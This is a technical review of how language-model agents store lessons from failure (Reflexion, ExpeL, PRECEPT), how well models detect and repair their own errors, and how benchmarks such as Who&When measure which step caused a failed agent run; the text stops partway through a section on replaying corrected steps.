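# Verbal memory and structured rule stores for language-model agents: how reliable is self-correction in language?

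## Two ways for an agent to store what it learned from a failure

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and then leaves fixed. An agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions in an environment and reading the results. Ordinary software connects the model to the environment. It gives the model a description of the situation, carries out the action the model writes, and returns the result. The prompts, tools and control code make up the agent's scaffold.

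An agent with fixed weights and no external memory carries nothing over from one attempt to the next. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant that returns to the same codebase every Monday, rereads the same README, and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. The usual remedy is an external memory, which the scaffold writes to after one attempt and reads from during the next. It can store lessons from failure in two main ways. Verbal memory keeps the lesson as ordinary prose and puts it in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts. A structured rule store keeps the lesson in a fixed form, such as a condition paired with an action, that ordinary code can look up or check.

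### Memory beside fixed weights

*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for an agent with memory. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ, and the scaffold fetches mₜ = Retrieve(M, oₜ), the contents of the memory store M that seem relevant to oₜ. The model then picks an action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ; θ), where I is the standing instructions and θ is the model's weights. The trajectory τ = (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (oₙ, aₙ) records every observation and action in one attempt, in order.

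Since θ stays constant, whatever the agent learns has to reach the model through mₜ. The exception is code that blocks an action after the model has chosen aₜ. Some structured designs depend on such code, but the formula has no term for it.

Storing lessons as text avoids some drawbacks of retraining, the more obvious way to teach a model. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) objects that reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to reward, needs many trial runs and expensive computation. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) adds that fine-tuning on one kind of task can make a model worse at others, and that outsiders could use the strongest models of the time, GPT-4 and Claude, only through an API, without access to the weights. A person can also open a memory written in prose, read it and delete a line that looks wrong.

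The simplest memory would store old trajectories. Because a trajectory is long and includes the agent's mistakes as well as its correct steps, most designs store something shorter that a model or a program has extracted from it.

### The Reflexion loop

Shinn and colleagues' Reflexion system has three parts: an Actor that attempts the task, an Evaluator that scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model that writes about what went wrong. The Actor and the Self-Reflection model are language models with different prompts. The Evaluator can be a language model or a few lines of code.

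One of their examples comes from *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text simulation of household chores with 134 test tasks of six types, set in unfamiliar rooms. The Actor had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searched the drawers one by one, then found a mug on desk 1 and picked it up. The description of desk 1 had also listed a lamp, but the Actor went looking for one elsewhere. It ended up at desk 2, which had no lamp, and twice gave the command to use one, with no effect.

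The Evaluator then judges the attempt. ALFWorld gives only outcome feedback, which shows whether the whole attempt succeeded, so Shinn and colleagues added a rule of thumb that counts an agent as stuck if it repeats the same action and gets the same response for more than three rounds, or takes more than 30 actions in all. For factual questions, the Evaluator can be code that compares the answer with the correct one. For programming, it can run unit tests, small checks that feed a function an input and compare the output with the expected value. A failed unit test is step-level feedback because it identifies the input on which the function failed.

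After a failure, the Self-Reflection model receives the trajectory, the verdict and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection that explains the failure and gives a plan for next time. In the mug case, it wrote a short first-person paragraph that included "I should have looked for the desklamp first" and the lamp's location, desk 1. The scaffold adds the reflection to the memory, resets the environment and starts the Actor again with the reflection in its prompt. The loop runs until the Evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out.

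On the second attempt the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and finished. It still took the mug first, so the reflection's advice about the order of the search seems to have had no effect. The useful part was probably the location of the lamp.

Shinn and colleagues usually capped the memory at one to three reflections, because the models of 2023 could process only a limited amount of text at once. According to an online review of the published code, also titled *Reflexion*, the program keeps a plain list for each task and pastes the last three entries into the prompt, with no search step. The programming version starts with an empty list for every new problem.

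The idea became popular because of a score on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). GPT-4 solved 80.1% of the problems when it wrote one answer to each, and 91.0% with the Reflexion loop. In that loop, the model wrote up to six unit tests of its own for each problem, ran its function against them, reflected on any failure and rewrote the function. Shinn and colleagues counted the final version as a first submission because the tests came from the model and not from the benchmark.

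That result dates from 2023. Frontier models now score 95% or more on HumanEval, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. The loop is still in use, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) reimplements it with the same limit of three reflections, dropping the oldest when a new one arrives. In this version, an Evaluator scores the agent after each action.

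### ExpeL's shared list of insights

Reflexion improves repeated attempts at one task, but a note that the lamp is on desk 1 is of no use in another house. Zhao and colleagues wanted lessons that carry over to tasks the agent has never tried. Their agent, ExpeL (for "experiential learning"), first works through a set of training tasks, using the Reflexion loop to retry the ones it fails, and keeps every trajectory, successful or not.

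A language model then turns this pool into a single list of insights. At each step it sees the current list and either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task or a batch of successes from different tasks. It replies with at most four commands. ADD writes a new insight with an importance count of two. EDIT rewrites an existing insight and UPVOTE endorses one, and each raises the insight's count by one. DOWNVOTE disagrees with an insight and lowers its count by one. An insight is removed when its count reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues added the counts because even a successful trajectory can contain poor moves and lead to a bad insight.

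At test time the agent gets one attempt per task. The scaffold puts the whole list of insights into every prompt, along with the past successes whose task descriptions are most similar to the new one. It measures similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. One insight from the household tasks was that, when searching for an item, the agent should "consider its nature and its typical usage". With that insight in the prompt, the agent looked for a pan on the stove burners instead of starting with drawers and countertops, as it had before.

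Much of the research on agent memory uses tasks from a small set of simulated environments, such as ALFWorld. *WebShop*, by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), is a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written requests, where code scores each purchase by how well it matches the request. In *ScienceWorld*, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), an agent carries out elementary-school science experiments in text, such as testing whether a fork conducts electricity, in 30 tasks across 10 topics. *ProST* (2025) describes AppWorld as a set of 750 tasks in which an agent writes code to operate nine simulated everyday apps, including Gmail and Venmo, through 457 programming interfaces.

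### Rules that code can look up

In both Reflexion and ExpeL, the last step is for the model to read the lesson and act on it. A structured rule store moves some of that work into code. A typical rule has a key, built from the conditions under which the rule applies, and a stored action. *PRECEPT* (Shahmansoori, 2026) sorts the condition codes alphabetically and joins them into one string, so the same conditions always give the same key. It keeps the rules in a hash table and uses exact-match lookup, which returns a rule only if its key equals the current key.

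In enforcement, code compares the model's proposed action with a list of options that have already failed. If the action is on the list, the code blocks or replaces it before it runs. Lookup instead supplies an answer, and a system can have either mechanism without the other.

### A closed port under both designs

Suppose an agent has to send hazardous goods by express service to Rotterdam. It books the port, the booking system returns the error code PORT-503, meaning that the port is closed, and the attempt fails. On a second attempt the agent books Hamburg, and the shipment goes through. (The case is invented, but the style of code is Shahmansoori's.)

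Under Reflexion, the model writes a reflection after the first attempt, such as "Rotterdam was closed, so next time I should send urgent hazardous cargo through another port, perhaps Hamburg." Hamburg is only a guess, because the model has not retried yet. The prompt for the second attempt includes this reflection, and the model follows it.

When a different order arrives a week later, Reflexion has nothing stored for it. ExpeL would, because it would have compared the failed booking with the successful one and added an insight to the shared list. But ExpeL instructs the model to write general rules that do not mention particular trials, so the insight might well be "if a port is closed, reroute through an open one", without naming Hamburg. The agent would see the name only if its search for similar successes retrieved the successful booking.

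After the failure, code records Rotterdam in the structured store as a failed option under the key EXPRESS+HAZMAT+PORT-503. After the success, it stores Hamburg as the action for the same key. Neither entry contains a reason. If next week's order has the same three codes, the program builds the same key and retrieves Hamburg. If the model proposes Rotterdam anyway, the check removes the proposal before it reaches the booking system.

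If the same order did not include express service, the key would be HAZMAT+PORT-503, and exact-match lookup would return nothing, although a human dispatcher would at least consider Hamburg. PRECEPT then falls back on a search for similar entries and on the model's own reasoning. A prose lesson, by contrast, is in the prompt whether or not it fits, and the model may apply it to any order that looks similar enough, including one that Hamburg cannot handle.

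A language model has to interpret something in both designs, but at different points. With prose, it works out why the booking failed (and may write down a false cause), judges whether the new order counts as urgent and hazardous, and turns the advice into a booking. With the rule store, most of the interpretation happens before the lookup. Someone or something has to turn "terminal suspended until further notice" into PORT-503. In Shahmansoori's experiments, the test generator supplied the vocabulary of codes, so the system did not have to discover it from raw text. Quantities need similar preparation. A designer has to divide weights such as 50 kg and 500 kg into classes before the hash table can use them. Even after a successful lookup, the model may still have to copy the answer correctly into its output, and Shahmansoori's analysis allows for error at that step.

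### Four choices under one label

Choosing between verbal and structured memory involves at least four decisions: who writes the lesson, what format it takes, how the agent finds it again, and whether code enforces it. The table shows how each is handled in Reflexion, ExpeL, PRECEPT, and Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft that Du also discusses.

| System | Who writes the lesson | Format | How the agent finds it | Enforcement |
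|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | The model, after a failure | Prose | The latest few go into the prompt | None |
| ExpeL | The model, after comparing attempts | Prose with vote counts, plus past successes | Whole list in the prompt; similarity search for successes | None |
| Voyager | The model; only verified routines enter the store | Runnable JavaScript | Through prose descriptions of each routine | None |
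| PRECEPT | Code, from the results of actions | Key and action | Exact match, then similarity | Code removes failed options |

Voyager is neither clearly a verbal memory nor clearly a structured rule store. It stores lessons as programs, which are highly structured, but the agent finds them through descriptions in ordinary language and doesn't have to use the one it finds. ExpeL is also less purely verbal than it looks, because it uses a numerical count to decide when to remove an insight from its list.

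A single study can also combine these choices in different ways. As a baseline for PRECEPT, Shahmansoori built an enhanced version of Reflexion that still stores lessons as prose, but its search first filters them by condition code. PRECEPT keeps its current rules in the hash table and also appends them to the model's prompt. The Hamburg rule can therefore influence a booking both as a value that code retrieves and as a line of text that the model can ignore.

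## Whether a model notices and repairs its own errors within a task

An agent can store a lesson from a failure only if something has detected the failure. In the Reflexion loop, the Evaluator does this. An agent without an Evaluator has to rely on the model to notice its own mistakes. Researchers have disagreed about how well models do that, partly because they use "self-correction" to mean different abilities.

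Detection, repair and recovery are worth separating. Detection is judging that an answer is wrong. Repair is fixing an answer after someone has pointed out an error. Recovery is correcting a mistake partway through a task, while the environment keeps returning results that may reveal it.

A model can be better at noticing its errors than at repairing them, or the reverse. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 grade-school maths problems and collected their wrong answers. In separate prompts, Li then asked each model whether its answer was correct, and asked it to check and fix the answer. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong answers as wrong but corrected only 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of its 148 wrong answers but corrected 43, so it must have fixed at least 28 that it had not recognised as wrong. Both models are old. Li also measured detection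 on wrong answers only, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%.

### Asking for a second look

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested "intrinsic self-correction", in which a model revises its answer without outside information. They used three prompts to have the model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell further on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

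The models could not distinguish their correct answers from their wrong ones. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems, and it changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA tend to look plausible, and asking a model to look for problems may be enough to push it towards one of them.

Earlier papers had reported large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues reproduced those gains by using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.8% to 89.7%. Accuracy cannot fall under that rule, because revision stops once an answer is correct. Each new try at a multiple-choice question also leaves fewer options, so even guessing would raise the score.

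Reflexion's experiment on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one source, relied on the correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 HotpotQA questions, and its initial accuracy was 49%. Self-correction raised accuracy to 59% when the process used the correct answers, but lowered it to 43% after two rounds without them.

A weak first prompt can also make self-correction look more effective than it is. Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own output, raised the score on one constrained writing task from 44.0% to 67.0%. But its review prompt gave fuller instructions than its first prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any revision, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

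They also objected that revision requires extra model calls, which a developer could use in other ways. In one comparison on GSM8K, copies of a model debated each problem, producing nine responses, and reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found these flaws across the wider literature. They concluded that no major study had shown a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check the names one at a time.

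Kamoi and colleagues thought the bottleneck was producing feedback, since models could usually revise well when the feedback was reliable. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) had similarly distinguished finding an error from fixing it. Kamoi and colleagues did accept Reflexion's household and programming experiments as fair tests, because the feedback came from the game environment or from running the code.

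### What has changed with newer models

Having a model review its own answer no longer generally makes the answer worse. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* on newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Self-review raised the score on every benchmark when the results were pooled across all models.

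The gains were largest on SAT, a type of puzzle where the solver must find true and false values that make a logical formula true. These values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% and did not change any correct answers to wrong ones.

On multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reasoning benchmark, the same model changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, correcting 10.6% of its answers and making 9.3% wrong. So the problem that Huang and colleagues identified remains when the model has no easy way to check an answer. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

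Stav and colleagues compared the revised answer with a single first answer, not with a majority vote that used the same amount of computation. Their results therefore don't show whether revision is the best use of the extra computation.

Part of the improvement probably comes from training. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and their training material includes many chains that go wrong and then turn back. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured the effect by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Tsui then calculated a "blind spot":

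blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A blind spot of 0% means that the location of the error makes no difference, and 100% means that the model never recovers from the error in its own text. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training, while reasoning models had a small one or none. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models must often have had the knowledge to correct the error.

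That result concerns planted errors, some as simple as a wrong sum. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch many of the others in either place.

If a reasoning model already backtracks while writing its first answer, a later review has fewer errors to find. This would fit the results of *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. Over five turns in which the models could revise freely, the pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 27.5% to 29.1% for GPT-5, but fell from 8.1% to 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1. After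 the first turn, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70% less reasoning and mostly confirmed its earlier answer instead of looking for a new approach.

Results varied somewhat between fields, and Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law problems by revising alone. But most of the models stopped revising after three or four turns, when most of their answers were still failing, which suggests that their weakness is in detecting errors.

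### Recovery while the task is still running

An agent working on a website or desktop sees a result after every action, which can reveal a mistake. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents then recover without help. They collected 1,259 recorded attempts at computer tasks, such as browsing and editing spreadsheets, and marked 1,403 errors in them. In one attempt, an agent had to enter a departure city on an airline's site but typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead. It noticed one step later and had reopened the airline's page after three more steps.

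The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52%. On desktop tasks the rate was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60.9% for Kimi K2.5 and 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A different agent, running on GPT-5, recovered from 32.8% of its errors on a separate set of web tasks. This lower figure may partly reflect the data, because the web recordings have no screenshots and so provide less evidence to confirm a recovery. The rate rose by about 20 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks, so the strongest models of late 2026, which are not among those tested, may well recover more often.

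Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though one recovery took 78. In 172 cases, the agent recovered while showing no sign of noticing the error. For example, it might switch back and forth between two product pages and then choose the right product. A memory system that records only the mistakes an agent acknowledges would miss these cases.

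Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, independently made the first set of labels. Three student researchers then checked every label, and they reviewed the whole recording together whenever the models disagreed. The researchers could see the models' labels and explanations, which may have made agreement more likely.

Duan and colleagues also asked whether recovering from one error helps an agent recover from the next. They formed 613 pairs of errors in which the agent had recovered from the earlier error before the later one began. The agent recovered from 56.8% of the later errors. The rate was 76.0% when the two errors were of the same type and 47.5% when they were not.

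They suggest that the agent reuses what worked the first time. It may, but the comparison cannot show this, because every pair starts with an error that the agent fixed. A later error of the same type is therefore of a type the agent could already fix on this task, while an error of a different type may be much harder. The gap could appear even if the agent learned nothing from the first recovery. The overall rate of 56.8% is also not far above the 52% for all errors. In 200 of the pairs, both errors were of the same type, so the agent often made a similar error later in the same attempt after recovering from the first.

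Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. An attempt with partial recovery must contain at least two errors, so that group probably includes more of the difficult tasks. An error that remains at the end may also be the reason the task failed. These figures are consistent with the idea that one remaining error can cause a task to fail, but they do not measure how much recovery improves the odds of completion.

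*TEC* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. The researchers asked 46 people to answer 58 factual questions using web search. After a wrong answer, each person learned that it was wrong, watched a replay of the search, recorded a diagnosis and a plan, and tried again. The models were also told when an answer was wrong, given a record of their previous attempt, and asked to reflect on it.

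People and the best model setup, GPT-4o-mini with tools for searching and reading pages, did about equally well on the first try. The model answered 58.6% of questions correctly and people answered 56.6%. Of the questions they first got wrong, people solved 74.5% within five tries and the model solved 50.0%. After a failure, people's searches moved further from the wording and meaning of the original question, while the models mostly rephrased their earlier searches. One question asked who first sang "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes". A participant answered Gertrude Niesen, decided they had misread the question, and on the second try found Tamara Drasin, who sang it on Broadway in 1933. An agent that controlled a web browser kept answering Niesen for three tries.

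This is weak evidence about current models. Zhang and colleagues tested only GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The 50.0% is also based on only 24 questions that the agent failed at first, 12 of which it later solved.

### What the outside signal has to contain

The models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment learned only that an answer was wrong. More specific feedback can improve results substantially. When Lee and colleagues told each model which checklist items its answer had missed, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 94.7% by the fifth turn, compared with 31.3% without guidance, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it received the whole checklist without being told which items it had missed. When the feedback covered only half of the items, models addressed those but struggled with the rest.

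The models could evidently make most of the repairs once they knew what to repair. But part of the gain is due to the test's design. The checklist was also the marking scheme, so a model could improve its score by adding the listed points even if its first answer contained no errors.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) varied the amount of information more gradually. They planted errors in good answers to difficult questions, many of them about software or mathematics. One error removed a condition from a database command, so that it would delete every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the answers. The table shows how often each model fixed the planted error.

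| Information in the prompt | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A problem exists | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A bare verdict added only 3.4 points for the stronger model and 10.3 for the weaker one. Every answer here contained a planted error, so a verdict could only prompt the model to look harder. Huang and colleagues got large gains from verdicts based on the correct answers, but their experiment measured an additional benefit, because the verdicts also kept the model from changing answers that were already right.

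Even after reading full feedback on how to fix the errors, Qwen3-8B left about a fifth of them in place. *Feedback Friction* (2025) describes a similar resistance to outside feedback. Its experiments ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and reasoning complexity as explanations. Changing how the model samples its answers helped only modestly.

A designer without unit tests or another outside check might use a second language model as the Evaluator, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest a limit to this. They selected cases in which a model fixed its error with feedback but not without it, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two answers was better. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the corrected answer in 80.9% of the cases from Qwen3-8B, but in only 54.6% of those from Gemini 3 Flash, which is much closer to it in ability. Gemini 3 Flash did no better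 when judging its own cases, at 54.4%.

These were single answers, not agent trajectories. If the pattern carries over to agents, an Evaluator about as capable as the Actor will tend to miss the failures that the Actor could not have fixed alone, which are the ones where a stored lesson would help most.

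## Finding the step that caused a failure

After an agent detects that it has failed, it must find the cause before it can write a useful lesson. If it identifies the wrong action, it may write a lesson that warns against something harmless and leaves the real mistake uncorrected. Failure attribution is the task of finding the step or agent whose error caused a failed attempt.

Most research on failure attribution uses multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles, such as planning and web search, take turns on one task. Finding the step that caused a failure in a single agent's long trajectory is the same problem, except that the agent responsible is already known.

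### The earliest decisive error

The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They write Z(τ) = 1 if trajectory τ failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. Suppose that agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep all the earlier steps, and adjust the later steps so that they follow correctly from the change. The result is a new trajectory τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾. The mistake is a decisive error if

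Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0.

A trajectory can contain several decisive errors, so the definition uses the earliest, made by agent i\* at step t\*. Agent accuracy is the share of failed trajectories for which a method correctly identifies i\*, and step accuracy is the share for which it correctly identifies t\*.

In this invented example, three agents have to find the price of three adult museum tickets for a Sunday:

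| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Requests the Sunday price |
| 2 | Searcher | Opens the price list and reports €12, which is the weekday price |
| 3 | Planner | Requests the rules on group discounts |
| 4 | Searcher | Reports that groups of three pay the full €12 each |
| 5 | Calculator | Multiplies €12 by three and answers €36 |

The Sunday price is €15, so the answer should be €45, and the earliest decisive error is at step 2. Suppose a judge, a model that reads the log and identifies the cause of the failure, picks step 4, where the Searcher repeats the wrong price. The judge has identified the right agent but the wrong step. The resulting lesson might be to read discount rules more carefully, but the useful lesson is to check which day a price applies to. With a single agent, agent accuracy is always 100%, so only step accuracy is informative.

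### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents whose logs have 5 to 130 steps. The tasks are questions that require tools such as a web browser. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log.

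Zhang and colleagues then used GPT-4o as the judge and tested three ways of reading the logs. In the first, the judge read the whole log at once. In the second, it read step by step and stopped at the first step it labeled a mistake. In the third, it did a binary search, repeatedly picking which half of the remaining log contained the error until one step was left. The table gives the results when the judge was not given the correct answer to the task.

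| Method | Agent accuracy, short logs | Step accuracy, short logs | Agent accuracy, Magentic-One | Step accuracy, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

On the short logs, all three methods found the step less often than random guessing would. Knowing the correct answer helped, raising the accuracy of step-by-step reading to 25.5% on those logs. The best average accuracies across all conditions were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, compared with about 20.6% and 11.6% for guessing.

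Step accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest logs, though the judge often chose a step near the labeled one. If an answer within five steps of the label counts as correct, the judge scores 43.1% on Magentic-One when it reads the whole log. But that window covers up to eleven steps, and some of the logs are not much longer than that.

### Newer models and fuller logs

Models have improved a good deal since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested several models on part of Who&When in October 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest step accuracy on the short logs, 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest on the long Magentic-One logs, 39.3%. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the Magentic-One logs but the right step in only 35.7%. The percentages fit a test set of about 63 short logs and 28 Magentic-One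 logs, so one Magentic-One log would change a score by about 3.6 points.

On the long logs, the commercial models scored between 25% and 39% at identifying the step that caused the failure, while the small open models scored between 0% and 11%. This gap seems larger than the "modest" advantage Zheng and colleagues describe.

They mainly asked whether small models contain information about the faulty step that doesn't reach their answers. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to score each step as faulty or not. The probe found the faulty step in 47.6% of the short logs, while a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters found it in at most 14.3% with ordinary prompts. They then found that some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, tended to focus on the faulty step. Feeding those heads' choice into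 the heads that produce the answer raised the model's own accuracy to 30.2%.

This suggests that some of the weakness lies in expressing a diagnosis rather than forming one. But unlike the prompted model, the probe was trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark, so it may have learned where labelled steps tend to occur or what they look like. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found similar shortcuts in other tests. In one dataset, whose creators had planted the errors, no reasoning text followed the faulty step, so picking the last step with reasoning text found the error 99.7% of the time.

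Another reason for low scores is that the Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimated that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the cases. Their own benchmark has 220 failed trajectories from three systems, with prompts, tool results and system descriptions. GPT-4o, working as an agent that could look up any step, identified the right agent in 65.9% of the trajectories and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and system descriptions, its accuracy fell to 54% for the agent and 17% for the step.

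An agent reflecting on its own failure is closer to the full-log condition, since its scaffold has the prompts and observations. But it usually lacks the correct answer, which GPT-4o had in that test. Without the answer, step accuracy on the full logs was 26.1%.

The judge was also worse at finding early errors. In Magentic-One's trajectories, it identified 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third and 52% of those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning mistake may have no visible effect until much later. Missing such mistakes limits what an agent can learn from failure, because a lesson about planning would probably apply to more tasks than a lesson about one late mistake.

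### Disagreement over the labels

Step accuracy is only as reliable as the labels it is measured against, and experts often disagree about those labels. The Who&When experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first labels and settled them by discussion. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 of the logs and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In seven of those, they could see no clear error at the labelled step. In nine, the system had dropped one plan and started another, and each plan could have its own decisive mistake.

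GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels that Ma and colleagues considered certain and 7% of the uncertain ones. Poor labels probably explain part of that gap, but logs that confuse experts may also be harder for models.

Chen and colleagues measured their annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Before any discussion, alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

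*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have more than one valid cause. Three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The experts sometimes disagreed because they had different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

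In and colleagues therefore ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how many runs had named them, and scored that ranking against the experts' ranking. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when widely agreed steps are near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One's logs and 0.79 on logs from automatically assembled systems, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings.

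They conclude that models looked bad at attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. The results show that models are far better than chance at finding steps that experts consider suspicious. But a ranking score is not comparable with step accuracy, and a step that only one expert marked may be a second valid cause or that expert's mistake, which can't be determined by marking steps in a log.

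Benchmarks also define the decisive step differently. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. Suppose the museum team also had a Checker that was supposed to verify prices, and it approved the €36. The decisive step would still be step 2 under Zhang and colleagues' definition, but it would be the Checker's step under Chen and colleagues' definition, because the team could have recovered until then.

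A judge can score much lower when its convention for choosing the failed step differs from the benchmark's. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined a benchmark in which agents often fail by leaving something out. Such an omission is labeled at the point where the agent gives up, so always naming the last step was right 96% of the time on one set of retail tasks. Mistral-Small-24B, which tended to name earlier steps, scored 41% on a set of airline tasks, and 85% after the researchers explained the convention to it.

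### Correcting the step and rerunning the task

An experiment can test whether a suspected step caused a failure without relying on anyone's label. It restores the environment to the moment before that step, replaces the action, and lets the agent continue. Ma and colleagues built a debugging method on this idea. A model splits the log into separate plans, picks a suspected step in each, and rewrites the plan or instruction there. The system then continues the run from that point three times.

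A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the correction but still make little progress. In one refuted case, the model had blamed a web-browsing agent for not finding a file it had already opened. Many other cases were inconclusive because the agents did not carry out the correction. For example, one agent was told to jump to the bottom of an article but had no tool for doing so, and it scrolled down only one page.

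Of the diagnoses for 99 suspected steps from Who&When tasks, 16% were validated, 21% were refuted, 58% were inconclusive, and the rest led to partial progress. About 17.6% of the reruns succeeded. By comparison, having the model critique and revise the final answer repaired none of the 26 failed tasks.

But an agent may succeed on a rerun by luck. *MASIF* (2026) tested this by restarting failed runs without correcting anything. In a system for solving maths problems, 42.1% of the failed runs then succeeded, and correcting a suspected step gave no clear further benefit. Ma and colleagues reported their highest success rate, 49%, on the same type of maths system and the same dataset. They had no uncorrected reruns for comparison, so much of that 49% may be due to luck.

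Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, include this control in their score:

causal repair = success rate after the corrected action − success rate after the original action

Each rate is estimated from five continuations that start at the same step. The test environment simulates the back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and update stock. Failed trajectories average 66 steps. The judge reads one and proposes a single replacement action at one step, but it cannot give the agent written advice.

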